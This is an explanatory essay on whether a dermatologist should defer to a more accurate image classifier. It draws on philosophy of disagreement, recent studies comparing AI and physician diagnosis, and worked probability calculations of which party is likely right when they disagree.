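# Should a clinician defer to a more reliable algorithm when she cannot find an error in her own reasoning?

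## What is the problem?

Software that reads medical images sometimes proposes a different diagnosis from that of a clinician who has examined the same patient. If the software has the better record and she can find nothing wrong with her own reasoning, should she defer to it? The question belongs partly to epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and reasonable belief, and partly to medical ethics. It is also a practical question. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) cites American Medical Association figures showing that more than 80% of doctors use AI, with 17% using it for diagnosis. Doctors and AI's advocates disagree sharply about how far its use should go. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a recent article in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that AI already outperforms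 physicians at diagnosis and that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse.

Suppose a dermatologist examines a mole and judges it benign. An image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures how to sort new ones into categories, labels a photograph of the same mole malignant. On moles like this one, the classifier is right 90% of the time and the dermatologist 80% (these figures are illustrative). The classifier outputs only the label, without reasons. The dermatologist looks at the mole again, rechecks the features she relied on and the weight she gave each, and finds no mistake.

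Either her reasoning was correct and the classifier is wrong (the sound case), or her reasoning contains a mistake that she cannot detect (the hidden-error case). For example, she may have learned long ago to read a certain faint pattern as harmless when it isn't. The two cases look the same to her, because she checks for a mistake with the same perception and training that would have produced it.

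A diagnosis is still more likely to be right if the clinician rechecks her reasoning and finds no error. Suppose that 80 of her 100 diagnoses are right, and that rechecking exposes 5 of the 20 errors without leading her to reject any correct diagnosis. Of the 95 diagnoses that remain, 80 are right, so her success rate among them is about 84%, up from 80%. But the 15 remaining errors feel the same to her as the 80 correct diagnoses, and another check of the same kind will not separate them.

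Even that calculation may be too favorable to her. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found that students kept their original diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct answer as an incorrect one. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that students who reflected on skin lesions became more accurate, but their confidence hardly changed and their calibration, the match between how sure they were and how often they were right, did not improve. An experienced dermatologist may well be better at this than a student, but her undiminished confidence after a recheck is still weak evidence that her reasoning is sound.

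### Some terms

Reliability is the share of cases of a given kind that a person or a system gets right. A classifier can be reliable on moles in general and unreliable on a particular sort of mole or skin. A clinician defers to an algorithm when she adopts its verdict in place of her own, and overrules it when she keeps her own verdict despite its disagreement. She can also move partway toward the algorithm's verdict by changing her credence, which is her degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. If the dermatologist's credence that the mole is benign falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when she sees the classifier's label, she has given the label some weight without deferring to it.

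A black box is a system whose user cannot inspect or follow how it gets from input to output. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, explain why many medical classifiers are black boxes. Engineers built older programs, called expert systems, from rules that human specialists already used, so one could retrace which rules had led to a diagnosis. A deep neural network passes the image through layers of simple calculations instead of applying such rules. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those calculations, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels on the training pictures. Anyone can see the input and output, and an engineer can write down each calculation, but the dermatologist cannot learn from either why the network classified this mole as malignant.

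First-order evidence is evidence about the patient, such as the look of the mole. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has judged the first-order evidence. The standard medical illustration comes from the philosopher David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), which imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, prescribes drugs, and then learns from a nurse that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The lack of sleep is not evidence about the patient's condition, but the resident knows how people reason without sleep and so becomes less confident in the diagnosis and the prescription, at least until a careful recheck. The dermatologist is in one respect worse off, because she has already rechecked her reasoning and it changed nothing.

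The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a second example, in which a person could be impaired without noticing. A pilot, Aisha, correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that damages reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time, so flying on over the Pacific looks reckless. But the risk of hypoxia doesn't change what the gauges show, which is that she has the fuel. Philosophers disagree about which of these considerations should govern her belief, and the same disagreement applies to the dermatologist.

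But the dermatologist's evidence is more mixed than Aisha's. Christensen illustrates mixed evidence with a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out their share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. For the friend who got $43, the other answer is partly direct evidence about the bill and partly evidence that one of them has made a mistake. Similarly, the classifier's label is direct evidence about the mole, as a laboratory result would be, and also a sign that the dermatologist may have misread the mole.

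The distinction matters because, as Christensen points out, people are fallible in two ways. They can reason perfectly from limited evidence and still reach a false conclusion, or they can draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence they have. If the photograph contains a regularity that no human eye picks up, the dermatologist may have judged everything available to her correctly and still be wrong about the mole. Changing her mind would then be much like accepting a surprising blood test. The hidden-error case is harder, since the label casts doubt on her ability to read the mole at all. The right reasons view adds a further difficulty. It holds that whoever judged the original evidence correctly should keep her conclusion, so what the dermatologist ought to believe depends on whether she judged it correctly, which she cannot check.

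How much another party's verdict should make someone doubt her own depends on who the other party is. An epistemic peer is someone known to be as likely as she is to judge a question correctly, and an epistemic superior is someone known to be more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates superiority with the same odds as the mole example, about 90% against about 80%. One peer may have more evidence and the other more skill, so long as the differences cancel out. The classifier is therefore the dermatologist's superior on moles of this kind, even though she has spoken to the patient and it has processed only a picture. Some authors dislike applying these terms to machines. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that philosophers usually define peers partly by traits such as intelligence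 and freedom from bias, which fit software badly, and that the word "disagreement" itself makes the system sound like a person. Defining peers and superiors by how likely they are to be right avoids most of this difficulty.

### Where the question came from

Philosophers began to study disagreement as a topic in its own right only in this century, and they mostly considered disagreements between people, such as two friends who calculate a bill differently or two siblings who remember the family piano in different rooms. These people can usually ask each other how they reached their answers, which often reveals the mistake. A clinician can't question a black-box algorithm in this way, and medical ethicists noticed this problem when classifiers began to match specialists in published tests.

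Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) describe the problem as a disagreement between peers. They imagine a clinician who concludes, with a confidence of 0.8, that a patient has skin disease x, while a machine learning algorithm diagnoses disease y with similar confidence. They ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior would be right to be angry because the algorithm had already given a clear diagnosis. Grote and Berens think she has very little basis for deciding. The algorithm offers no explanation that might change her mind. Its confidence score may not be comparable to hers, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident and people's reports of their own confidence can differ greatly from the mathematical notion. If both scores were accurate, she would have a clear rule for deciding. Without that, she can stick to her diagnosis or defer,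 and they consider it almost impossible to combine her judgment with the algorithm's.

Grote and Berens find no help in the philosophy of disagreement either. On the Equal Weight View, a clinician should become less confident when she learns that a peer has reached another conclusion, and they infer that she should defer. On the Steadfast View, her own belief has a privileged standing, so she may keep it. Grote and Berens call the result a stalemate. But the Equal Weight View does not seem to imply that she should defer. On that view, Christensen's diner should be about equally confident in $43 and $45, and a clinician who is equally confident in diagnoses x and y has not adopted the algorithm's diagnosis.

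Later authors have cited Grote and Berens for a stronger view than they hold. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites them in support of the claim that doctors will have an "epistemic obligation to defer" once AI surpasses them at key clinical tasks. Pozzi and colleagues count them among the proponents of what they call the deference approach, though in a milder version. Grote and Berens say that they do not intend to settle the philosophical debate, and that one might argue that, because the algorithm was probably trained on the opinions of several experts, deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice, especially for a novice". (Pozzi and colleagues quote this sentence but omit the mention of a novice.) Soon afterwards, however, Grote and Berens write that opacity and overconfidence currently prevent the clinician from assessing how well placed the algorithm is to judge, so a decision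 to defer "lacks proper epistemic support", even if she still finds it compelling.

Grote and Berens also worry about how deferring would affect medicine. A clinician who follows the algorithm can point to it if the diagnosis turns out wrong, while one who overrules it and errs looks as though she ignored evidence. This gives her a reason to defer that has nothing to do with the patient, and they fear it will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors choose the course that protects them from blame. She may also start to read the evidence so that it fits the algorithm's answer. They say none of this is a decisive argument against machine learning in medicine, but their view falls far short of saying that clinicians are obliged to defer.

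Bjerring and Busch drop the assumption of equality and do argue for the obligation. They suppose that AI systems will eventually outperform the best practitioners in particular medical domains. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret a magnetic resonance image should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and is more often right. If an AI system knows more than the specialist and is more often right, then by analogy she should align her verdict with the system's. Bjerring and Busch call this obligation prima facie, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and they mainly aim to show that fulfilling it conflicts with patient-centred care.

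The analogy is persuasive for their general practitioner, who is unsure and so gives up little by taking advice. But the dermatologist has a definite diagnosis and has checked her reasoning twice, and it is disputed whether the obligation applies to her too. Pozzi and colleagues also doubt the premise. They think researchers often inflate claims about the accuracy of medical AI, and that it is too hasty to treat a system as an expert because it performs well.

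### Belief, treatment and policy

"Should she defer?" combines questions that can have different answers. One is what credence she should now have that the mole is malignant. This can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she can suspend judgement if the considerations seem evenly balanced.

Deciding what to do for the patient is separate from deciding what to believe, because a clinician can suspend judgement, but waiting is still a course of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement describes a doctor whose colleagues all agree that the choice between surgery and continued medication is too close to call. She should probably suspend judgement about which is better, but if she deliberates for days, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days. The dermatologist, likewise, either removes the mole or leaves it. She might reasonably send it for biopsy because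 of the classifier's warning while still believing that it is probably benign.

A hospital faces a further question, because its rule for such conflicts has to cover novices as well as experts, and patients nobody has met yet. It cannot tell clinicians to defer when their reasoning contains a hidden error and overrule when it is sound, since nobody can tell at the time which case they are in. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a conflict between physician and system triggers a second opinion from another physician. The second physician can give reasons, but one with the same training may have the same blind spot, and Pozzi and colleagues add that in an emergency such as a clot in the lung, the delay could itself harm the patient. The European Union's AI Act instead calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to disregard or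 override the output. Pozzi and colleagues observe that provisions of this kind leave clinicians to work out when they should do so.

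## How can she know that the algorithm is more reliable than she is?

A real dermatologist doesn't have accuracy figures for herself and the software, as she does in the mole example (80% and 90%). She may have a published accuracy for the software, which its developers measured on other patients, but she has only an impression of her own record. To conclude that the software is more reliable, she would need a study that tested both of them on the same cases and checked their answers against diagnoses made independently of either. She would also need reason to think that the result applies to her, her clinic and this mole.

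Such comparisons used to be scarce. A 2020 review covered ten years of studies comparing deep-learning systems with expert clinicians at reading medical images. According to The Biomedical Scientist, it found two eligible randomised trials and 81 other studies. Only nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning they collected information about patients over time, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. The average comparison group had four experts. The evidence is now better, though the strongest of it concerns written records, not images.

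### Diagnosis from written records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's large language model o1 on 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They used each patient's record as it stood at three points: after a nurse's first assessment (triage), after an emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two attending physicians (fully trained doctors) received the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists and mostly could not tell which came from the model. A list counted as a success if it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

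The same two graders set the study's reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as true. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), each grader read the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They then settled their disagreements in person.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
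|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Among 76 patients, o1's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at triage, when the least information was available, to two at admission, when the record was full. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

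The measure is also generous, because it gives credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the model's list. In another part of the same study, an early version of o1 listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but ranked it first in only 52%. The lower figure is closer to what reliability means for a dermatologist who calls a mole benign, since she gives a single answer.

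The model and the two physicians worked only from the written observations of the nurses and doctors who saw the patients. From the second stage on, the text also included the emergency physician's own reasoning about the case. The result therefore shows that o1 diagnosed better from these notes than two of the treating doctors' colleagues did, but not that it diagnosed better than the treating doctors themselves.

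A larger test by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2026, removes some of that help. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the work, describes a test in which a physician or an AI system starts with a short case summary and must ask for everything else. A separate language model acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only in reply to a direct question. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. It updates its working hypotheses as the answers come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

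ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 published cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. The figures were 80.3% and 46.8% on 325 emergency department records. Another AI system decided whether each answer matched the documented outcome.

These margins are far too large to be chance, but the published cases are not representative. Journals print them because they are hard, and a generalist would normally call in a specialist for such a patient. The emergency records are closer to ordinary work. They also help to address the suspicion that a language model does well on published cases because it was trained on them. There is some basis for that suspicion. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) mentions that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did significantly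 worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. Brodeur and colleagues checked for the same effect and found that the model they tested was 79.8% accurate on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% accurate on later ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

How well an AI system compares with doctors depends heavily on which doctors. *Performance evaluation of large language models* (2026) reports that, for 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, got 90.0% of the main diagnoses right, while junior physicians got 77.5%. *Quo Vadis* also cites a meta-analysis that pooled 83 studies, in which the models averaged 52.1% accuracy, about level with non-expert physicians and 15.8 points behind experts. Many of those models are now old, so the average is a poor guide to current systems. But the gap between expert and non-expert physicians doesn't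 depend on the age of the software, and a system can overtake non-experts long before it overtakes experts.

### Diagnosis from images

General-purpose models have a much worse record on visual tasks such as reading a mole. Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, showed photographs of 20 nail disorders to 17 dermatologists and to four free chatbots that accept images. The dermatologists' main diagnosis was right in 70.6% of cases and the chatbots' in 25.0%. Even when an alternative diagnosis counted as a success, the chatbots identified only 13.9% of tumours, compared with 52.3% of other conditions. Several chatbots recommended antifungal treatment for melanomas or other tumours under the nail.

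The study is small, and some features of it may have favoured the dermatologists. The researchers took the photographs from public sources and altered them so that the models could not recognise them, and they acknowledge that the alterations may have hurt the software more than the people. Nobody had trained the four models on nail disease, and newer models have since replaced them, so we can infer little from the study about a classifier built for moles. It does show that a reputation for accuracy in one kind of task is no guide to accuracy in another, so a dermatologist who has read about o1 in the emergency department has learned almost nothing about the software that labelled her photograph.

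Software built for one kind of image had done much better years earlier. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2016 study in which a program had to tell returning brain tumours from tissue damage caused by radiation. It got 12 of 15 cases right, while two expert neuroradiologists who had the same scans got 7 and 8. They also cite De Fauw and colleagues (2018), who trained a network on 14,884 scans of the retina to recommend how urgently a patient should see a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study.

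De Fauw and colleagues also found that the differences between software and clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians had the information they ordinarily have, including the patient's history and the clinical notes. The dermatologist has likewise asked the patient whether the mole has changed, seen the rest of the skin, and formed her verdict from all of it. To decide whether to defer, she needs a comparison between the classifier with its photograph and a clinician with everything a clinician normally knows. A study that gives both sides only the same photograph can test who reads photographs better, but it will tend to make the classifier look better, relative to her, than it is in the clinic.

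### Are the claims inflated?

Drogt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* that many such claims rest on unconvincing or poorly reported evidence. They say the claims often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding.

The complaint about empirical grounding applies less to the newest results than to the older ones. Brodeur and colleagues selected real patients at random, gave the model and the physicians the same information, and hid the source of each answer from the graders. They also report that the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, or on a set of six long-established test cases. They call the emergency department experiment a proof of concept because doctors there are often deciding how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them,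 and can leave the exact diagnosis until later.

On specificity, Drogt and colleagues have a better case, and the history of this paper illustrates it. The 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title and claimed superhuman abilities in every experiment. The version in *Science* dropped the word and added a warning that the study covered only text, whereas clinicians also use what they see and hear. The preprint's description was inflated, but the results barely changed between versions. At triage, o1 scored 65.8% in the preprint and 67.1% in the journal.

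*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) calls studies of this kind "scientifically invalid" because they make physicians work from text written by other clinicians, which is the AI's "home turf". This goes too far. A text-only test is a valid test of diagnosis from text, and doctors do give opinions on patients they know only from a record. The objection would work against the claim that the model would beat a doctor at the bedside, but Brodeur and colleagues don't claim that. By late 2026 it is reasonable to believe that some AI systems diagnose better than many physicians from the same written information, but it doesn't follow that a particular classifier is better than a particular dermatologist at diagnosing moles.

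### Trusting a system without understanding it

Even after a good comparison, the dermatologist can't follow how the system works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, disagree with people who think this alone should stop her from relying on it. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she doesn't know how it reached them. In their example, medical staff may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable, even though none of them could reconstruct the calculation.

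The difficulty then moves to establishing that the system is reliable, for which Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
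- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field.

For the mole classifier, these might be a test against biopsy results, a check that the label stays the same when the photograph is slightly darker, a few years of use in other clinics, and the approval of experienced dermatologists.

Computational reliabilism gives a good answer to the objection that opacity rules out trust, but it helps less with disagreement. A system can be right most of the time, say 70%, and a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time would still be foolish to defer to it. Deferring makes sense only if the system is more reliable than she is, and none of the four indicators measures her reliability. Also, if dermatologists came to trust the classifier because it usually agreed with them, their approval is little evidence of its reliability when it disagrees.

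Durán and Jongsma, too, separate believing a result from acting on it, and they leave the patient's values to the second step. In medicine, however, it is hard to keep values out of the first step. Many classifiers compute a score and print "malignant" when it passes a threshold. Whoever set the threshold had to decide how many unnecessary biopsies to accept to avoid one missed cancer. If they set it low, the classifier will, by design, label many harmless moles malignant. So the dermatologist can't know what the label is evidence for until she knows something about the value judgement behind it.

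### Opaque drugs and opaque tests

Medicine already relies on many things that nobody fully understands. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They quote at length from the side that thinks accuracy matters more, whose leading figure is the ethicist Alex John London. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants although the mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear, because experience and trials show that the drugs work. London argues that theories about why a treatment works have often proved less dependable than careful tests of whether it does. If that is good enough for a drug, it should be good enough for an algorithm. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in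 Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View: a clinician may use the output of a black box that has passed the same standards of safety and reliability as drugs and devices. (Holm himself thinks that decisions shared with a patient also call for an explanation.)

Durán and Jongsma also compare algorithms to MRI scanners. Physicians use these scanners without being able to explain fully how they work, and we still hold physicians responsible for how they use them.

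One reply in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that results generalize better for drugs than for algorithms. Doctors often assume that the effect of a drug in a trial will carry over to patients outside it, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Another reply is that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows which factors she has weighed for the individual patient, whereas with a black box she doesn't know which factors counted. If her patient's age or ethnicity was very rare among the people in the lithium trials, for example, she can decide against the drug.

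Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can do the same with an algorithm, by comparing her patient with the people whose data trained it. They are right, but the comparison depends on developers publishing who those people were, and it works only for characteristics that somebody recorded. Age and skin type will usually be recorded, but the make of the camera, or the ink that a surgeon drew around a suspicious mole, may not be, and either can affect a network's output.

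The comparison with drugs also leaves out the dermatologist's own judgment. She has already assessed the mole that the classifier labels, so to accept its label over her own, she needs to know that it is more accurate than she is. A drug produces no diagnosis that could conflict with hers. A blood test can contradict her opinion, but it measures something she can't perceive, so she has no reading of her own to give up and needs to know only that the test is accurate.

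### From a published accuracy to this mole

Suppose a manufacturer reports, truthfully, that its classifier was right about 900 of 1,000 moles. Of these moles, 900 were of common kinds and 100 were on palms or soles. The classifier got 828 of the common moles right (92%) and 72 of the others (72%). A dermatologist who got 80% of each kind right would be ten points behind overall, and yet for a mole on the sole of the foot she would be the more reliable of the two. (The figures are again illustrative.)

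Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups, a test's accuracy can differ between them, and the statistics alone don't determine which group's figure should apply to her. A narrower group may resemble her more closely, but it has fewer cases, and for a mole on the sole of a woman in her sixties, photographed with this particular camera, there may be none. Brand and colleagues' study, for example, included only 20 nails. One chatbot was right about 5 of them, and the 95% confidence interval around that 25% runs from about 11% to 47%. Only two of the 20 cases were malignant tumours, too few to support any conclusion about such tumours.

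Clinicians' reliability is uneven too. The dermatology residents in that study did well on conditions they often saw, such as fungal infection, psoriasis and melanoma, but struggled with rare ones. A dermatologist deciding how much weight to give the classifier therefore needs to know how accurate both she and the classifier are on moles of this sort, and she may not be able to learn either from overall averages.

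#### Other clinics and other equipment

By the same arithmetic, a system can become less reliable without anyone altering it. If a clinic specialises in feet and half the moles it sees are on soles, the classifier will be about 82% accurate there. This is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it is later used on.

An algorithm's reliability can change with the equipment as well as with the patients. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. The staff could at least see that they had no result. A system that returned a confident label for every dark photograph would be more dangerous. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of IBM's Watson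 for Oncology differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen, and they conclude that the conditions of reliability vary from one institution to another.

A clinic can check the published figure by running the classifier on photographs of its own past patients and comparing the labels with what the moles turned out to be. This is probably the most useful thing a hospital could do for the dermatologist, because it tests the system on her kind of patient and with her camera. The check only works for moles whose correct diagnosis the clinic knows.

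#### Errors in the answer key

An accuracy figure measures agreement with a reference standard, and people make the reference standard. Suppose the dermatologists who labelled 100 moles all tended to read a certain faint malignant pattern as harmless, and so mislabelled 10 of them. A classifier that reproduced their labels exactly would score 100% despite being wrong about those 10 moles, while a clinician who judged every mole correctly would score 90%. The published comparison would therefore rank the classifier above the more accurate clinician. A classifier trained on such labels also could not reveal the same habit in a dermatologist, because it would have learned the habit too.

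How serious this problem is depends on where the labels come from. A pathologist's examination of the removed tissue is better evidence than a vote among dermatologists who looked at the photograph. The physicians who set the reference diagnoses for Brodeur and colleagues had the safeguard of seeing how each patient fared later, which the model and its competitors could not see. Scoring the answers still required judgement. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists of diagnoses, although their disagreements were often about how close a diagnosis was to the correct one, not about which diagnosis was correct.

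#### Her own record

Even if the classifier's accuracy were measured perfectly, the dermatologist would still need to know her own. The published studies compare software with a group of clinicians, and she may be well above or below the group's average. In the nail study, the overall average was 70.6%, but residents averaged 58.3%, board-certified dermatologists 70.8%, and specialists in nail disease 85.0%. A system with 75% accuracy would outperform the average dermatologist on those cases, which would give a resident good reason to defer to it, but not a nail specialist.

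The average for the group that most resembles her in training and experience is a better estimate of her reliability than the overall average. To improve on that estimate, she would have to measure her own reliability. By the usual statistical formula, a study needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 90% reliability. She may well see that many moles in a few months, but she won't learn the truth about most of them. She sends tissue to a pathologist when she suspects cancer, but usually leaves a mole in place when she judges it benign. If she was wrong, the patient may return a year later or go to another doctor. Her record is therefore least complete for malignant moles that she called benign, which is the mistake she would be making now if the classifier is right.

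## Once the two disagree, how likely is the algorithm to be right?

Suppose the dermatologist can trust that, on moles like this one, the classifier is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. The 90% covers all such moles, including the many on which the two agree, so it isn't the probability that the label "malignant" is correct now that they disagree. If their errors are independent, meaning that the classifier does equally well on the moles she gets right and the moles she gets wrong, a disagreement makes each of them less likely to be right. The classifier is then right in about 69% of their disagreements.

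### The basic result

On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two parties who disagree is right. Let a be the algorithm's reliability, c the clinician's, and d the share of all cases in which they disagree. Let x be the share of all cases in which only the algorithm is right, and y the share in which only the clinician is. Together these make up the disagreements:

x + y = d

The algorithm's reliability is x plus the share of cases that both get right, and the clinician's is y plus that same share. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases that both get right:

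x − y = a − c

Adding the two equations gives 2x = d + a − c, so the algorithm's share of the disagreements is:

x/d = 1/2 + (a − c)/(2d)

This holds however the two parties' errors are related, because the relation affects the result only through d. A clinic can find d by counting disagreements, without learning who was right in any of them, but it can't find a and c that way.

If an algorithm is right 95% of the time, a clinician is right 85%, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 18.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85), and the algorithm is right in 77% of those. If they have the same accuracy but disagree in only 12% of cases, the algorithm is right in 92% of those.

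For given error rates, fewer disagreements favour the algorithm because they mean that the two share more errors, and the clinician cannot correct an error she shares. If the algorithm makes 5 errors in 100 cases, she makes 15, and they disagree in 12, then they must share 4 errors. That leaves 11 cases in which only she is wrong and 1 in which only the algorithm is. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an equation linking the disagreement rate to the correlation between the two parties' errors, by which a rate of 12% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. A clinician who wants her dissent to count should therefore want her errors to be as different from the algorithm's as possible.

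This can help her only to a limited extent. Disagreements are most frequent when the two never make the same error. Here that would mean 20 disagreements in 100 cases, with the algorithm right in 15, so the algorithm must be right in at least 75% of disagreements. For the dermatologist and her classifier, the minimum is two-thirds. Whenever the algorithm is more reliable on a yes-or-no question, it is right in more than half of the disagreements, and someone who knows nothing else about the case should accept its answer.

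Rechecking makes the algorithm slightly less likely to be right when the two disagree. In the earlier example, the dermatologist was left with 80 correct diagnoses and 15 errors after a recheck. If the classifier is right about 90% of the moles in each group, it contradicts her on 8 of the correct diagnoses and on 13 or 14 of the errors. The share of disagreements in which the classifier is right therefore falls from 69% to 63%.

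Disagreement can be much more common than in these examples. *CheXthought* (2026) compared three AI models that handle both images and text with human readers of chest X-rays. The models and readers disagreed on 32.3% of findings, about as often as the readers disagreed with each other (31.8%). At that rate, an algorithm ten percentage points more reliable than the clinician would be right in only about 65% of their disagreements. Two parties who disagree on 32% of yes-or-no questions must also have error rates that add up to at least 32%, so they can't both be right 90% of the time.

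In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), eleven consultant radiologists and a model looked at brain scans made without contrast dye and predicted whether the tumour would light up once the patient had received the dye. The radiologists scored 69.8% and the model 82.4%, on a measure that gives equal weight to tumours that do and don't light up. The reported agreement statistic implies that the model and the radiologists disagreed on roughly a third of the scans. The model would then have been right in about 70% of those disagreements and the radiologists in the other 30%.

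### When both can be wrong

If the question has more than two possible answers, the clinician and the algorithm can disagree and both be wrong. In Grote and Berens's example, the patient may have neither disease x nor disease y.

Let w be the share of all cases in which the two give different answers and both are wrong. The share of disagreements in which the algorithm is right becomes 1/2 + (a − c − w)/(2d), and the clinician's share becomes 1/2 − (a − c + w)/(2d). Both shares fall by w/(2d), so the more reliable party is still more likely to be right than the other, but it may be right in less than half of the disagreements.

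How much this matters depends on how many diagnoses the clinician must choose among. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025) asked 157 dermatologists and residents to diagnose suspicious pigmented lesions on the face from magnified photographs, then checked the 2,445 answers against laboratory examination of the tissue (*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*). Participants were right 71.2% of the time when deciding only whether a lesion was melanoma, but 48.7% of the time when choosing among six diagnoses.

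Suppose that an algorithm gets 60% of such six-way questions right and a clinician 50%, that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they name different diseases three times out of four. They then disagree in 65% of cases. The algorithm is right in 46% of these disagreements, the clinician in 31%, and neither in 23%. So when they disagree, the algorithm is more likely than the clinician to be right, but it is still wrong more than half the time. She therefore has good reason to look for a third diagnosis instead of choosing between the two.

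### The direction of the disagreement

The formula treats all disagreements alike, but the dermatologist also knows that the classifier labelled the mole malignant and she judged it benign. When a disease is rare, which of them called it malignant can matter more than the difference in their reliability.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease. The algorithm detects 95% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The clinician's sensitivity is 85% and her specificity is 88%. Assume also that their errors are independent given disease status, meaning that among the sick, and separately among the healthy, an error by one doesn't change the probability of an error by the other.

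| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the disease | 81 | 119 |
| Only the algorithm flags it | 14 | 871 |
| Only the clinician flags it | 4 | 1,069 |
| Neither flags it | 1 | 7,841 |

The two disagree about 1,958 patients, and the algorithm is right about 1,083 of them, or 55%. That average combines two very different groups. Of the 885 patients whom only the algorithm flags, 14 have the disease, so the clinician is right more than 98% of the time. When only she flags the disease, the algorithm is right more than 99% of the time. In both groups, whoever judges the patient healthy is nearly always right, because at this prevalence nearly everyone is healthy.

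The clinician may still need to act when only the algorithm flags the disease. Such a patient has a 1.6% chance of being ill, compared with 1% before either assessment and about 0.01% if both had given the all-clear. She can therefore be right to believe that the patient is healthy and still have learned something worrying. Whether a 1.6% risk justifies a further test depends on the harms of testing and of missing the disease.

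The answer depends on how common the disease is. With these figures, a flag from the algorithm that the clinician doesn't share is about 1.6 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 1.6. If 20% of patients have the disease, a patient flagged only by the algorithm has a 29% chance of having it, and if half have it, the chance is 62%. The algorithm is more likely to be right than the clinician only when prevalence exceeds about 38%. The dermatologist therefore can't simply apply the 69% to the mole she is examining. She would need to know how often the classifier calls benign moles malignant, how often she misses malignant ones, and how common malignancy is among moles like this one.

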